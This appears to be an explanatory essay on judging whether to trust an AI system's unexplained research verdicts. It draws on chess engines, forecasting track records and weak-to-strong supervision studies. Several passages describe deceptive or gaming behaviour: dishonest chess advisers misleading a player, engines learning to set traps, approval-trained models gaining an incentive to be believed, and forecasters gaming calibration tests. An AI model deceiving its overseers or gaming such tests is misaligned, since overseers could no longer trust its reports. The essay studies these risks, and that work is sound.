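People can also contribute without being able to override the AI. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made for written cases. The researchers pooled these answers, and nobody read the AI's answer and then decided whether to believe it. The pooled answers were more accurate than those from people or models alone, because people and models made different mistakes.

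The team could do the same by writing down its own probability that B is better before seeing the verdict, then combining the two figures with weights fixed in advance. The engineer's resignation would still justify an exception. If the team keeps a list of its exceptions, it can count in a few years how many were real broken-leg cases.

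## What did engine-assisted chess show about following unexplained advice?

Chess players who consult an engine, a program that plays chess, face the same choice as the clinicians at every move. The engine recommends a move and scores the position but gives no reasons. Most competitions forbid engines during play, but a few allow them, and results from those competitions go back to the 1990s.

### Teams of people and engines

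In June 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he had devised called Advanced Chess. History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* describes a six-game match in which both players could consult engines and large databases of past games. They won two games each and drew two, The Independent reported, and Kasparov then won a five-minute play-off. Since both players had engines, the match couldn't show how much the engines helped. León kept the format for five years, then returned to unaided play, according to ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov*.

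The most famous result came in 2005, in an online "freestyle" tournament that allowed almost any kind of help. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, beating teams of strong grandmasters. Their US ratings were 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters are usually above 2500. (Stephen and Cramton, in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, put Stephen's rating slightly lower, at 1381.)

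The result is real, but the lesson people often draw from it, that a good way of working with computers matters more than skill at chess, is mostly a guess. Nobody entered the same three computers without the amateurs, and one tournament isn't enough to distinguish good method from good luck. ChessBase reported that Cramton later qualified for another final in the series, in eighth place, so luck probably doesn't fully explain the result. But ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) describes a qualifier with 112 participants in which a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first. This is evidence against the lesson, though it is also only one event.

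People can also follow an engine too readily. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, a grandmaster describes playing against the engine Stockfish with help from another engine, Rybka. The grandmaster noticed the position was going wrong, panicked, and "blindly followed Rybka's top suggestion". The move lost a pawn for nothing, and the grandmaster calls it the decisive mistake.

### Does the person still add anything?

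Correspondence chess gives players days or weeks for each move, and its international federation lets them use engines freely. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how a person could once beat opponents who had the same engines. In a game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, the engines of the time favoured castling, which led to an endgame where White had an extra pawn but Black could set up a blockade and draw. Edwards moved a rook instead and won. This was a real broken-leg case, because Edwards knew a decisive fact that lay too far ahead for the engines to find.

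Edwards reports that such chances have nearly vanished since engines began to use neural networks. Edwards won the 32nd world championship, which ended in 2022, with two wins and 14 draws, and even the two wins owed little to better play. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) explains that one opponent apparently made a clerical error in registering a move, and the other seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Only one of the other 120 games was won through ordinary play.

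*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that around 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments now end in draws. Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, helped set up a 78-game tournament to try a scoring system that distinguishes between kinds of draw. At a 98% draw rate, only one or two of those games would have a winner.

This doesn't prove that people add nothing. If both sides have engines that almost never lose, a person could improve the moves a little and still draw every game. Edwards thinks people can still help with very slow plans in blocked positions. In one game from the final, Edwards took 37 moves to induce a single pawn advance. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is long enough for the opponent to claim a draw.

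None of these events matched such teams against the same engines playing alone, with equal hardware and time, which is the comparison needed to measure the person's contribution. The closest evidence comes from other tasks, where people who could veto the AI's decisions usually made results worse if the AI was already better than they were.

### How does a player test a move without reasons?

The simplest way for a player to test an engine's move is to play out the lines. If the move seems to lose a piece, the player can make the capture on an analysis board and see how the engine replies. Edwards played such a move against Evgeny Lobanov in 2017. Black appears to win a piece, but four moves later White has a winning bishop capture. A player who follows the line that far has found a reason for the move, even without an explanation from the engine.

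The team considering project B could try something similar by asking the system what it expects at each stage and raising objections. But the system's replies would only be more forecasts. The rules of chess determine exactly what position a given four moves will produce, whereas nobody knows what the fourth month of a research project will look like. A pilot study is a closer equivalent, because the team actually carries out the first steps.

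Players also compare engines. If two engines disagree, the position is worth a closer look. Their agreement is less informative if they share a blind spot, as engines did in the game against Cruzado Duenas. The same is true of AI systems from different companies.

Finally, a player can test the advice by its results, for example by having an engine play both sides of the position many times. For positions with seven or fewer pieces, databases called tablebases already list the outcome under perfect play. Researchers can run repeated trials only when experiments are short, and they have nothing like a tablebase.

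### Teaching grandmasters by example

All these tests help a player judge one move at a time. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried instead to teach people the judgment of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead along many lines of play. Schut and colleagues compared the line it preferred with lines it rejected, and recorded the activity of its neural network at each step. They then looked for a direction *v* in that activity along which the preferred line always scored at least as high:

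minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the network's activity at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is its activity at the same step of a rejected line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's components, so keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Each direction found this way is a candidate "concept", a possible idea behind the plan.

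To find the useful concepts among the candidates, Schut and colleagues tested each one on an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished version in positions illustrating that concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others, to see whether it improved more than it did after training on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

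Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then each solved puzzles covering three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no explanation or name for the concepts. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
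| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first put the bishop somewhere else, so that Black would attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to the same square. This seemingly pointless detour drew the pawn forward, which weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost.

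The scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because results this mixed imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Chance alone would still be unlikely to explain the gain, but its size is quite uncertain.

It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may only have become more willing to play strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, notes that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move but didn't choose it, so a little more boldness could have raised their scores. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle this, but only the experiment with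 an earlier version of AlphaZero included such a comparison.

Even so, this is a promising way to deal with judgments that have no fuller argument behind them. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying them, but the grandmasters seem to have learned something anyway. Existing human vocabulary may not describe a strong engine's concepts well. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a grandmaster-level network, but with only 50–65% accuracy in its deeper layers.

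A research team could study past pairs of projects that a system treats as similar to A and B, then test itself on new pairs. But a chess puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, which is a sensible standard when AlphaZero is known to be far stronger than any person. A research team that learned this way would pick up the system's mistakes along with its insights, so it would need to score itself against experimental results.

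### Advice that a weaker player can use

A strong move can be bad advice because players often take an engine's recommendation and then can't follow it up, when the move works only if the next five are equally precise. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built engines that account for whether a player can follow up a move.

In the "tag team" games, each side had a strong engine and a weak one. A coin toss before every move decided which engine played it, and the two could not consult each other. In the "hand and brain" games, the strong engine named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one chose the move. The weak engine was Maia, a program that imitates human players, here trained on games by people at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. The opposing side paired an identical Maia with Leela, an open-source engine modelled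 on AlphaZero.

The best new engine in the tag-team games looked two half-moves ahead, allowed for Maia's likely moves, and chose the move with the highest expected chance of winning. Its team scored 66.5% against Leela's team, counting a draw as half a win. The same engine scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. A different design did best at hand and brain, scoring about 60%, but it scored just 0.5% against Leela in ordinary chess.

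The tag-team engine played slightly weaker moves than Leela so that its partner would play better ones. Its moves lowered its team's winning chances by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Its partner's moves lowered them by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. Part of this difference came from setting traps for the weak player on the other side, which doesn't help someone seeking advice.

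The weak partners were programs, and the advisers did best with the partner they were built for. Hamade and colleagues also paired the look-ahead engine with imitations of 23 individual players. The engine still used a generic Maia to predict their moves, and its median score fell to 53.3%. Advisers trained with Maia lost when paired with a weakened version of Stockfish, which makes different kinds of mistakes from Maia.

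Which project is better for the research team therefore depends on who will make the later decisions. Project B might be better if the AI system made all of them, but worse if the team had to run it without understanding why it was promising. When asking for a recommendation, the team should tell the system who will do the work and how often they can ask for help. The team could also choose a project it knows how to continue if the advice stops, even if the system expects slightly less from that project.

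### Choosing among advisers when some are lying

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a trial on the forum LessWrong in which some advisers, unlike the engines discussed so far, were trying to mislead the player they advised. A weak player, Alex, played a computer opponent with advice from three stronger players. One (Zane) was honest, and the other two secretly wanted Alex to lose. Alex knew about the deception but not who was behind it.

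Alex won, but afterwards put 70% on Aphyer, a dishonest adviser, being the honest one. Aphyer had planned to build trust with good advice and betray Alex later, but the computer opponent played so badly that the game was effectively over before Aphyer could do so. A record of good advice is poor evidence of honesty if a dishonest adviser would have given the same advice up to that point.

At one point, all three advisers privately thought a certain queen move was best, and the honest adviser recommended it. Aphyer, one of the dishonest advisers, argued against it by inventing a worry that Black could trap the queen, and Alex played something safer. When they checked the game with an engine afterwards, they found that Black could have trapped the queen, so the move would have been a serious mistake. Later, Zane suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simpler winning position, but the others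 distrusted the suggestion because it looked like a trick.

Alex judged the moves themselves and mostly ignored the question of who was honest. Alex took agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good, and avoided positions that looked risky. Judging a suggested move was much easier for Alex than coming up with one, and Alex thought the advice had led to better moves than playing alone.

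This is very weak evidence that a person can benefit from advisers without knowing which ones to trust. Zane organised only two games and thought that the gap in skill was too small. Alex could also judge many of the moves unaided, which the team can't do with an illegible verdict. Like a debate between AI systems, the method depends on the person being able to judge something for themselves.

### Where chess stops being a guide

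Players trust engines because engines have beaten people in a huge number of games, and nobody disputes who won. The rules of chess also stay fixed, so an engine that was strong last year is no weaker today. A research system's advice can go out of date as the field changes, because the system may have learned from projects that used older models and methods. Researchers may also disagree about whether a finished project was worth doing.

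The amount of feedback differs just as much. Developers trained the Maia engines on tens of millions of human games, and AlphaZero could generate as many games as it needed by playing itself. The system that picks the better of two AI research ideas was trained on 6,000 pairs, and a year-long alignment project adds only one example.

An ordinary engine also gains nothing from being believed. It is built to win the game on the board, and its evaluation of a position is the same whether or not anyone acts on it. A change of goal can easily alter this, as Hamade and colleagues' engines show. Once they could predict a weak player on the other side, they began to set traps because traps helped them win. Training on people's approval can give a language model a similar incentive, and the team can't rule that out just because people have done well by trusting chess engines.

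## What would a track record have to show?

A research system will not have a chess engine's record, so the team has to work out what kind of record would be enough. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked a similar question about people. They expected to disagree, because Kahneman had long documented errors of intuition, while Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, whose hunches were often right. But they agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the person must have had a good chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

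Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't say how. Interviewers later helped them identify the cues they were using, some of which were new to the medical literature.

Confidence is not one of the conditions for trusting a judgment. People tend to feel sure when everything they know about a case fits together, even if they know little and much of it is redundant. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt certain which candidates for officer training would do well. Results from the training school showed that these assessments were almost worthless, but he continued to feel certain even after he learned this.

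People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so infected the patients with the disease the hunches predicted.

### Does research judgment meet the two conditions?

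Research does seem to contain cues worth learning. Wen and colleagues' system picked the winning idea in 77% of pairs, which would be very unlikely if nothing in a short summary predicted the result. Kahneman and Klein also note that where cues are weak, algorithms often beat people because they use the cues consistently. So an AI system might have useful judgment even in areas where experienced researchers have little.

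The second condition is harder to meet. Feedback on research is slow. Project B, for example, would take a year. It is also noisy, because a good idea can fail when an engineer leaves or a bug goes unnoticed. And it suffers from selection bias, because nobody learns how an unfunded project would have gone, and researchers publish successes more readily than failures.

An AI system can learn from thousands of finished papers without waiting for new results. But to check what it learned, the team needs outcomes the system hasn't seen, and it must wait a year to test a prediction about a year-long project.

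### How many verdicts are enough?

Suppose the team wants to be 95% confident that a system is wrong less than 1% of the time. If the system's true error rate were exactly 1% and its verdicts were independent, it would have a 0.99ⁿ chance of getting n verdicts right in a row. The team needs n to be large enough to make such a streak unlikely:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 verdicts without a mistake. If the system makes one mistake along the way, the number rises to 473.

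The team needs to know whether the system's judgment is better than its own. It doesn't need a 1% error rate, and no system that judges research ideas is anywhere near that. In the earlier example, the system and the team disagreed on 46% of pairs, and the system was right in 61% of those disagreements. The team would need about 130 disagreements, and so results from about 280 pairs, to have an 80% chance of confirming that the system is right in more than half of them (with a one-sided test at the 5% level).

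All these figures assume that each verdict is a separate piece of evidence. But ten verdicts on deception detectors may all depend on one belief about how models store information, and if that belief is wrong, most of the ten will be wrong together. When verdicts come in groups of m, with correlation ρ between the errors inside a group, the effective number is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 300 verdicts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 81, independent verdicts. Even if all 300 were right, the team could conclude only that the error rate was below about 3.6%. It would need around 1,100 such verdicts to match 299 independent ones. The formula is only an approximation for a record with no mistakes. Verdicts on new topics therefore add more to a record than extra verdicts on an old one.

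### Using the system's confidence

If a system gives probabilities, the team can check its calibration, as Gong and colleagues did for their journal-tier models: about 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence should be right. A well-calibrated system allows selective prediction, in which the team acts only on verdicts above some level of confidence and decides the rest itself. Here is how that might look for 300 verdicts:

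| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy if the team acts on this row and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| 80% | 80 | 64 | 85% |
| 65% | 100 | 65 | 76% |
| 55% | 80 | 44 | 70% |

If the team acts only on verdicts with at least 80% confidence, it follows 120 of the 300 and is right in 85% of those cases. But raising the threshold leaves fewer verdicts for estimating accuracy. In the top row, 38 of 40 verdicts were right, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 83% to 99%.

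A system can also be well calibrated without being skilled. If B is better in half of all pairs, a system that always gives B a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. The Brier score is a common measure that accounts for both calibration and skill. It is the average of (o − p)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, always answering 50% scores 0.25, and forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The system in the table scores 0.19.

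Even a score of 0.19 may not be impressive. If the newer of two ideas wins 80% of the time, a forecaster who gives every newer idea an 80% chance scores 0.16 without reading about either. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models with a base-rate forecast that ignores the content of the questions, and the team should do the same.

### How to pass a test while knowing nothing

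A forecaster who knows how the team will score the forecasts may score well without knowing anything about research. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simple example. Suppose the team checks only whether the average forecast matches how often the event happens. A forecaster can start at 50% and keep a running total of forecasts minus outcomes, counting an outcome as 100% if the event happens and 0% if it doesn't. The forecaster then predicts 100% whenever the total is below zero and 0% whenever it is above. This keeps the total within 50 percentage points of zero, so after 100 verdicts the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual frequency, regardless of the outcomes.

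Most people would spot that trick, because the 100% forecasts are often wrong. Full calibration is harder to fake, since forecasts at every level of confidence have to come true at the matching rate. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that it can still be faked. Any fixed forecasting rule can fail, because the event might happen exactly when the rule gives it less than a 50% chance. But a forecaster who picks forecasts partly at random can come as close to calibration as desired on any sequence of events.

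Better tests of the same general kind don't help much. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* describes Sandroni (2003) as one of a series of papers concluding that if someone who knows the true probabilities can pass a test by reporting them, a strategic forecaster who knows nothing can pass it too. Olszewski and Sandroni proved this for every test that is unlikely to fail a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, whatever those are, and that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way.

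Their proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent called Nature, who picks the outcomes. Imagine first that Nature has to commit to a set of probabilities and the forecaster can see them. The forecaster just announces those probabilities and almost certainly passes, by the first condition. Now reverse the order, so that the forecaster has to commit without knowing anything. By a minimax theorem, the order makes almost no difference in a game like this, as long as both sides can randomise. So there must be some random way of choosing forecasts that nearly always passes, whatever Nature does. (Much of the technical work goes into showing that the theorem applies, and the second condition is needed for that.)

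The result has practical limits. The forecaster has to know the test, and no single strategy can beat every test of this kind, so keeping the scoring method secret helps. The team could also demand a complete theory in advance, with a probability for every event under every possible history, because some tests that use such theories can't be gamed. The running-total trick also requires the forecaster to see each result before making the next forecast, so the system can't use it if it gives all its verdicts before any results come in.

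An AI system could game its calibration score without intending to. If developers reward a model for calibration over a long sequence of questions, training will strengthen whatever behavior raises the score, and some of that behavior may have little to do with the questions.

The most useful way around this problem is to compare two forecasters. *Comparative testing of experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. The test tracks a kind of reputation, which grows for whichever expert gave the higher probability to what happened.

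Suppose two forecasters judge the same 20 pairs of projects. One gives its favourite a 90% chance each time and is right 18 times. The other says 50% every time. Both are well calibrated, but the first gave the actual sequence of results a probability of 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², and the second gave it 0.5²⁰, which is about 1,600 times smaller. A forecaster that knows little can still be well calibrated, but it will give the actual results a lower probability than one that knows more.

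The team can act as the second forecaster by writing down its own probabilities, but the guarantee holds only if one of the two forecasters is informed. If neither the team nor the system has any information about goal shift, the comparison may still produce a winner.

### What does the record cover?

A track record is evidence about the kind of judgment it contains. Kahneman and Klein call it "fractionated expertise" when professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not others, and they think this is normal. Auditors may be good at judging hard data such as unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Experts, and anyone watching them, have difficulty telling where the skill stops.

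A system with 300 good verdicts on week-long benchmark experiments might have little skill at choosing year-long alignment projects. Even results from real experiments may not carry over. For example, a method found by Anthropic's automated alignment researchers failed to help a production model. Ideally, the team would list the decisions it expects to face and draw the test questions from that list at random. Similarly, to compare people with AI systems, the forecasting site Metaculus gave its human forecasters a random sample of the questions that the AI systems were about to answer, according to its *FutureEval spring results*.

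A team that funds only the proposals the system recommends also doesn't learn how the others would have done, so it can't tell how well the system chose. Suppose the system recommends 40 of 100 proposals and 30 of those succeed, which looks like a good record. The system has considerable skill if only six of the other 60 would have succeeded, but it did no better than choosing at random if 45 would have.

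The gap in the track record grows as the team trusts the system more, because fewer rejected projects go ahead and produce results. If the team always defers to the system, none do. The typhoid problem can also appear if the team gives its best engineers to the projects the system recommends, since those projects may then succeed because of the engineers.

### Keeping the record honest

The direct remedy is to run some rejected projects, chosen at random. If the team funds six of the 60 rejected proposals this way, each represents ten. With pairs like A and B, the team can run just one project from each pair, following the AI's verdict nine times out of ten and doing the opposite the tenth time. Over many pairs, it can then compare how recommended and rejected projects turn out. The people running a project shouldn't know whether the AI rejected it, because they may put less effort into it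 if they do.

This costs money, and a few projects provide little evidence. If one of the six succeeds, the true success rate among rejected proposals could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. Several teams would probably have to pool their results, or use short pilots in place of full projects. A team loses least by including proposals that the system only narrowly rejected, even if the system was right. But the team relies most on the system's confident verdicts, so the draw also has to include some confident rejections.

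Another remedy is to seal predictions in advance. Before work starts, someone records the verdict, its probability, and what will count as success on what date, and stores them where nobody can change them. This stops people from forgetting bad verdicts, redefining success afterwards, or copying another forecaster. But even specialists find it difficult to write questions with clear answers. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus canceled 30 of its 327 questions, and those were mostly about public events such as car deliveries and elections. "Did project B produce a useful result?" would be much harder to settle.

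Testing the system on finished projects would be quicker, but if the results were in its training data, it may be remembering rather than judging. Telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses and related research, describes an experiment in which models told to pretend ignorance had Brier scores that differed by 52% from the scores they should have matched. Search tools can also turn up articles written after the event. The safe approach is to use only questions settled after the model's training data ends and to block its access to later sources.

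By the time a year of results is in, the developer will probably have replaced the model that made the predictions. The team then has to decide how much of the old model's record applies to the new one, and short test questions that both models have answered may be the only way to check.

### How good are AI forecasts of real events?

Forecasts of public events are currently the best example of AI judgment with a proper track record. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, which, as Epoch AI points out, rules out contamination from training data. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. In October 2025 the best model in the comparison trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081 (lower is better), according to the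 institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026 several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

The human forecasts in that comparison come from a single round in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone, though they do better in teams, and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable as it ages, and it planned a new human round for the fall.

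Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters see the current market or crowd estimate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed 527 entries and found that 442 scored significantly worse than the estimate they had been shown. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest, the superforecasters and a system from Cassi AI, both beat the estimate when tested individually.

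The benchmark's baseline models scored 51.5 on these questions without seeing the estimate, and always answering 50% would have scored 50. When they saw the estimate they scored 68.1, but repeating it unchanged would have scored about 71. The team should therefore hide its own view from a research system, or test whether the system improves on that view.

Metaculus runs a fresher comparison, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems, and its head-to-head score for yes-or-no questions is much like Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test:

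100 × ln(AI team's probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

The AI team's score averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. Its average was −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the summer, a difference of about 0.3% that could easily be due to chance. The four best individual forecasters were still human.

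AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people, at least as teams. But finding this out took many questions, and the result is still imprecise. The spring score came from 99 shared questions, and its 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team might be better. Those questions also had answers within about five months. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's research on long-term political forecasts, in which experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. A verdict that depends on whether developers will change their training two years from now may resemble those forecasts more than the ones Metaculus scores.

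A system can be useful even if its forecasts are worse than those people already have. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) tested this on 4,974 questions. The best model had a Brier score of 0.095, worse than the 0.076 of an existing outside forecast. Yet combining that forecast with models' predictions, and giving the models more weight where they had done relatively well, improved the forecast's score by 3.35%. The team could likewise benefit from a system whose judgment is usually worse than the team's, provided their records show where the system tends to be right and the team wrong.

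## Can a weaker supervisor train and check a stronger judge?

Records like these show which of an AI system's verdicts to rely on. Training might also improve the verdicts, but few research projects finish each year with a clear result to train on. The team does have plenty of opinions, so its members could compare a thousand pairs of proposals and train a system on their choices. If those choices are right 60% of the time, the system might also be right 60% of the time, or it might be right more often.

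Weak-to-strong supervision means training a more capable model on labels from a less capable source. Researchers usually study it with two AI models, and the weaker one stands in for people.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the first large experiment of this kind at OpenAI. For each task they did the following:

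1. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

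PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1.

The students came from the GPT-4 family, and the weakest teachers were roughly as capable as GPT-2. Students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts:

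| Task | PGR with plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers; often above 0.5 for the largest students | A bonus for confidence, which raised PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers; up to about 0.4 when the gap was small | Several small steps, with mid-sized models as teachers in between |
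| Reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer) | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Training on the replies first, without the ratings, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

Reward modelling is the one of the three tasks most like choosing between projects A and B, because both mean picking the better of two options without a clear rule. The student recovered the least of the gap on this task, and Burns and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. Larger students with the same teacher recovered a larger share of the gap on language tasks but a smaller share in chess, so results may not improve as models grow.

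### Why a student can beat its teacher

Burns and colleagues suggest that the student has already learned most of what it needs from pretraining, when a model learns from a huge amount of text. The teacher's labels would then only have to show which of the student's abilities the task calls for.

Training rewards the student for reproducing every label, including the wrong ones. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue that a student still corrects mistakes in the labels when it can't copy them without making extra errors elsewhere.

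Lang and colleagues give the example of a crude rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy the rule exactly, but this is harder for a student that represents meaning. To copy the rule's mistake on "an incredible waste of two hours", it would have to label that review positive and "a horrible waste of two hours" negative. Suppose the rule makes ten such mistakes, and each of those reviews resembles four others that the rule labels correctly. If the student tends to label similar reviews alike, copying the ten mistakes will lead it to contradict about 40 correct labels, while correcting them will contradict only the ten wrong ones. When Lang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of a model that represents sentences by meaning, it outperformed the rule and did reasonably well on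 reviews that contained neither word.

The same reasoning shows when a student will copy the team's mistakes. If the team misjudges a proposal because someone misread a paragraph, its verdicts on similar proposals will mostly be right, and the student can learn to ignore the mistake. But if the team underrates every proposal about goal shift, the student sees the same error in all the similar examples and will probably learn to underrate those proposals too.

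Burns and colleagues found that the student often copied the teacher. In reward modelling, when the gap between the two was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the teacher needs to be accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training on its labels does harm.

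Other theories rely on some built-in advantage of the student. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, training that discourages the student from fitting every detail, and stopping training early. It examines whether the student needs any such advantage.

The confidence bonus in the table discourages copying by rewarding the student for firm predictions even when the teacher disagrees. This helps only if the firm predictions are right. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that a strong model can be confidently wrong in its teacher's blind spots, and suggests that the variance of the strong model's confidence scores could be an early sign of such errors.

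Copying may also be a bigger danger with human teachers. The students in these experiments had no particular practice at imitating small language models, whereas a future model will have been trained on an enormous amount of human opinion. If the team trains such a model on the team's choices, it could learn to predict what the team would pick, which would perfectly fit the training labels, including the mistaken ones.

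### Did the student already know the answers?

Burns and colleagues also point out that people can do most of the tasks in their experiments and wrote most of the pretraining text. That text probably included similar questions with their answers, which would make the student's knowledge unusually easy to draw out.

Later work supports the idea that pretraining matters a great deal. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of language model versions saved at different points in pretraining. Early versions failed to beat their teachers, later ones succeeded, and the shift was fairly abrupt. In the paper's mathematical model, the student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by the teacher's bias. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves for small two-layer networks that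 a weak teacher can bring out knowledge from pretraining without erasing the student's other abilities. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows how a student can learn the easy parts of a task from its teacher and get the hard parts from its own pretraining.

Students seem to learn something from their teachers as well. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes 180 training runs whose PGR averages about 0.46. On questions that the teacher got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, and it could hardly have learned those answers from the teacher. On questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Some of those answers may be luck, but the student probably picked up part of the teacher's knowledge.

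Students also gained more when their mistakes differed from the teacher's. Across 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, so using one model to supervise its successor may become less useful over time.

In one of Burns and colleagues' smaller experiments, the student was an image model that had learned from pictures without labels, so it hadn't already seen the answers. It still did much better than its weak teacher. A student can therefore outperform its teacher without having seen the answers, at least in recognising images.

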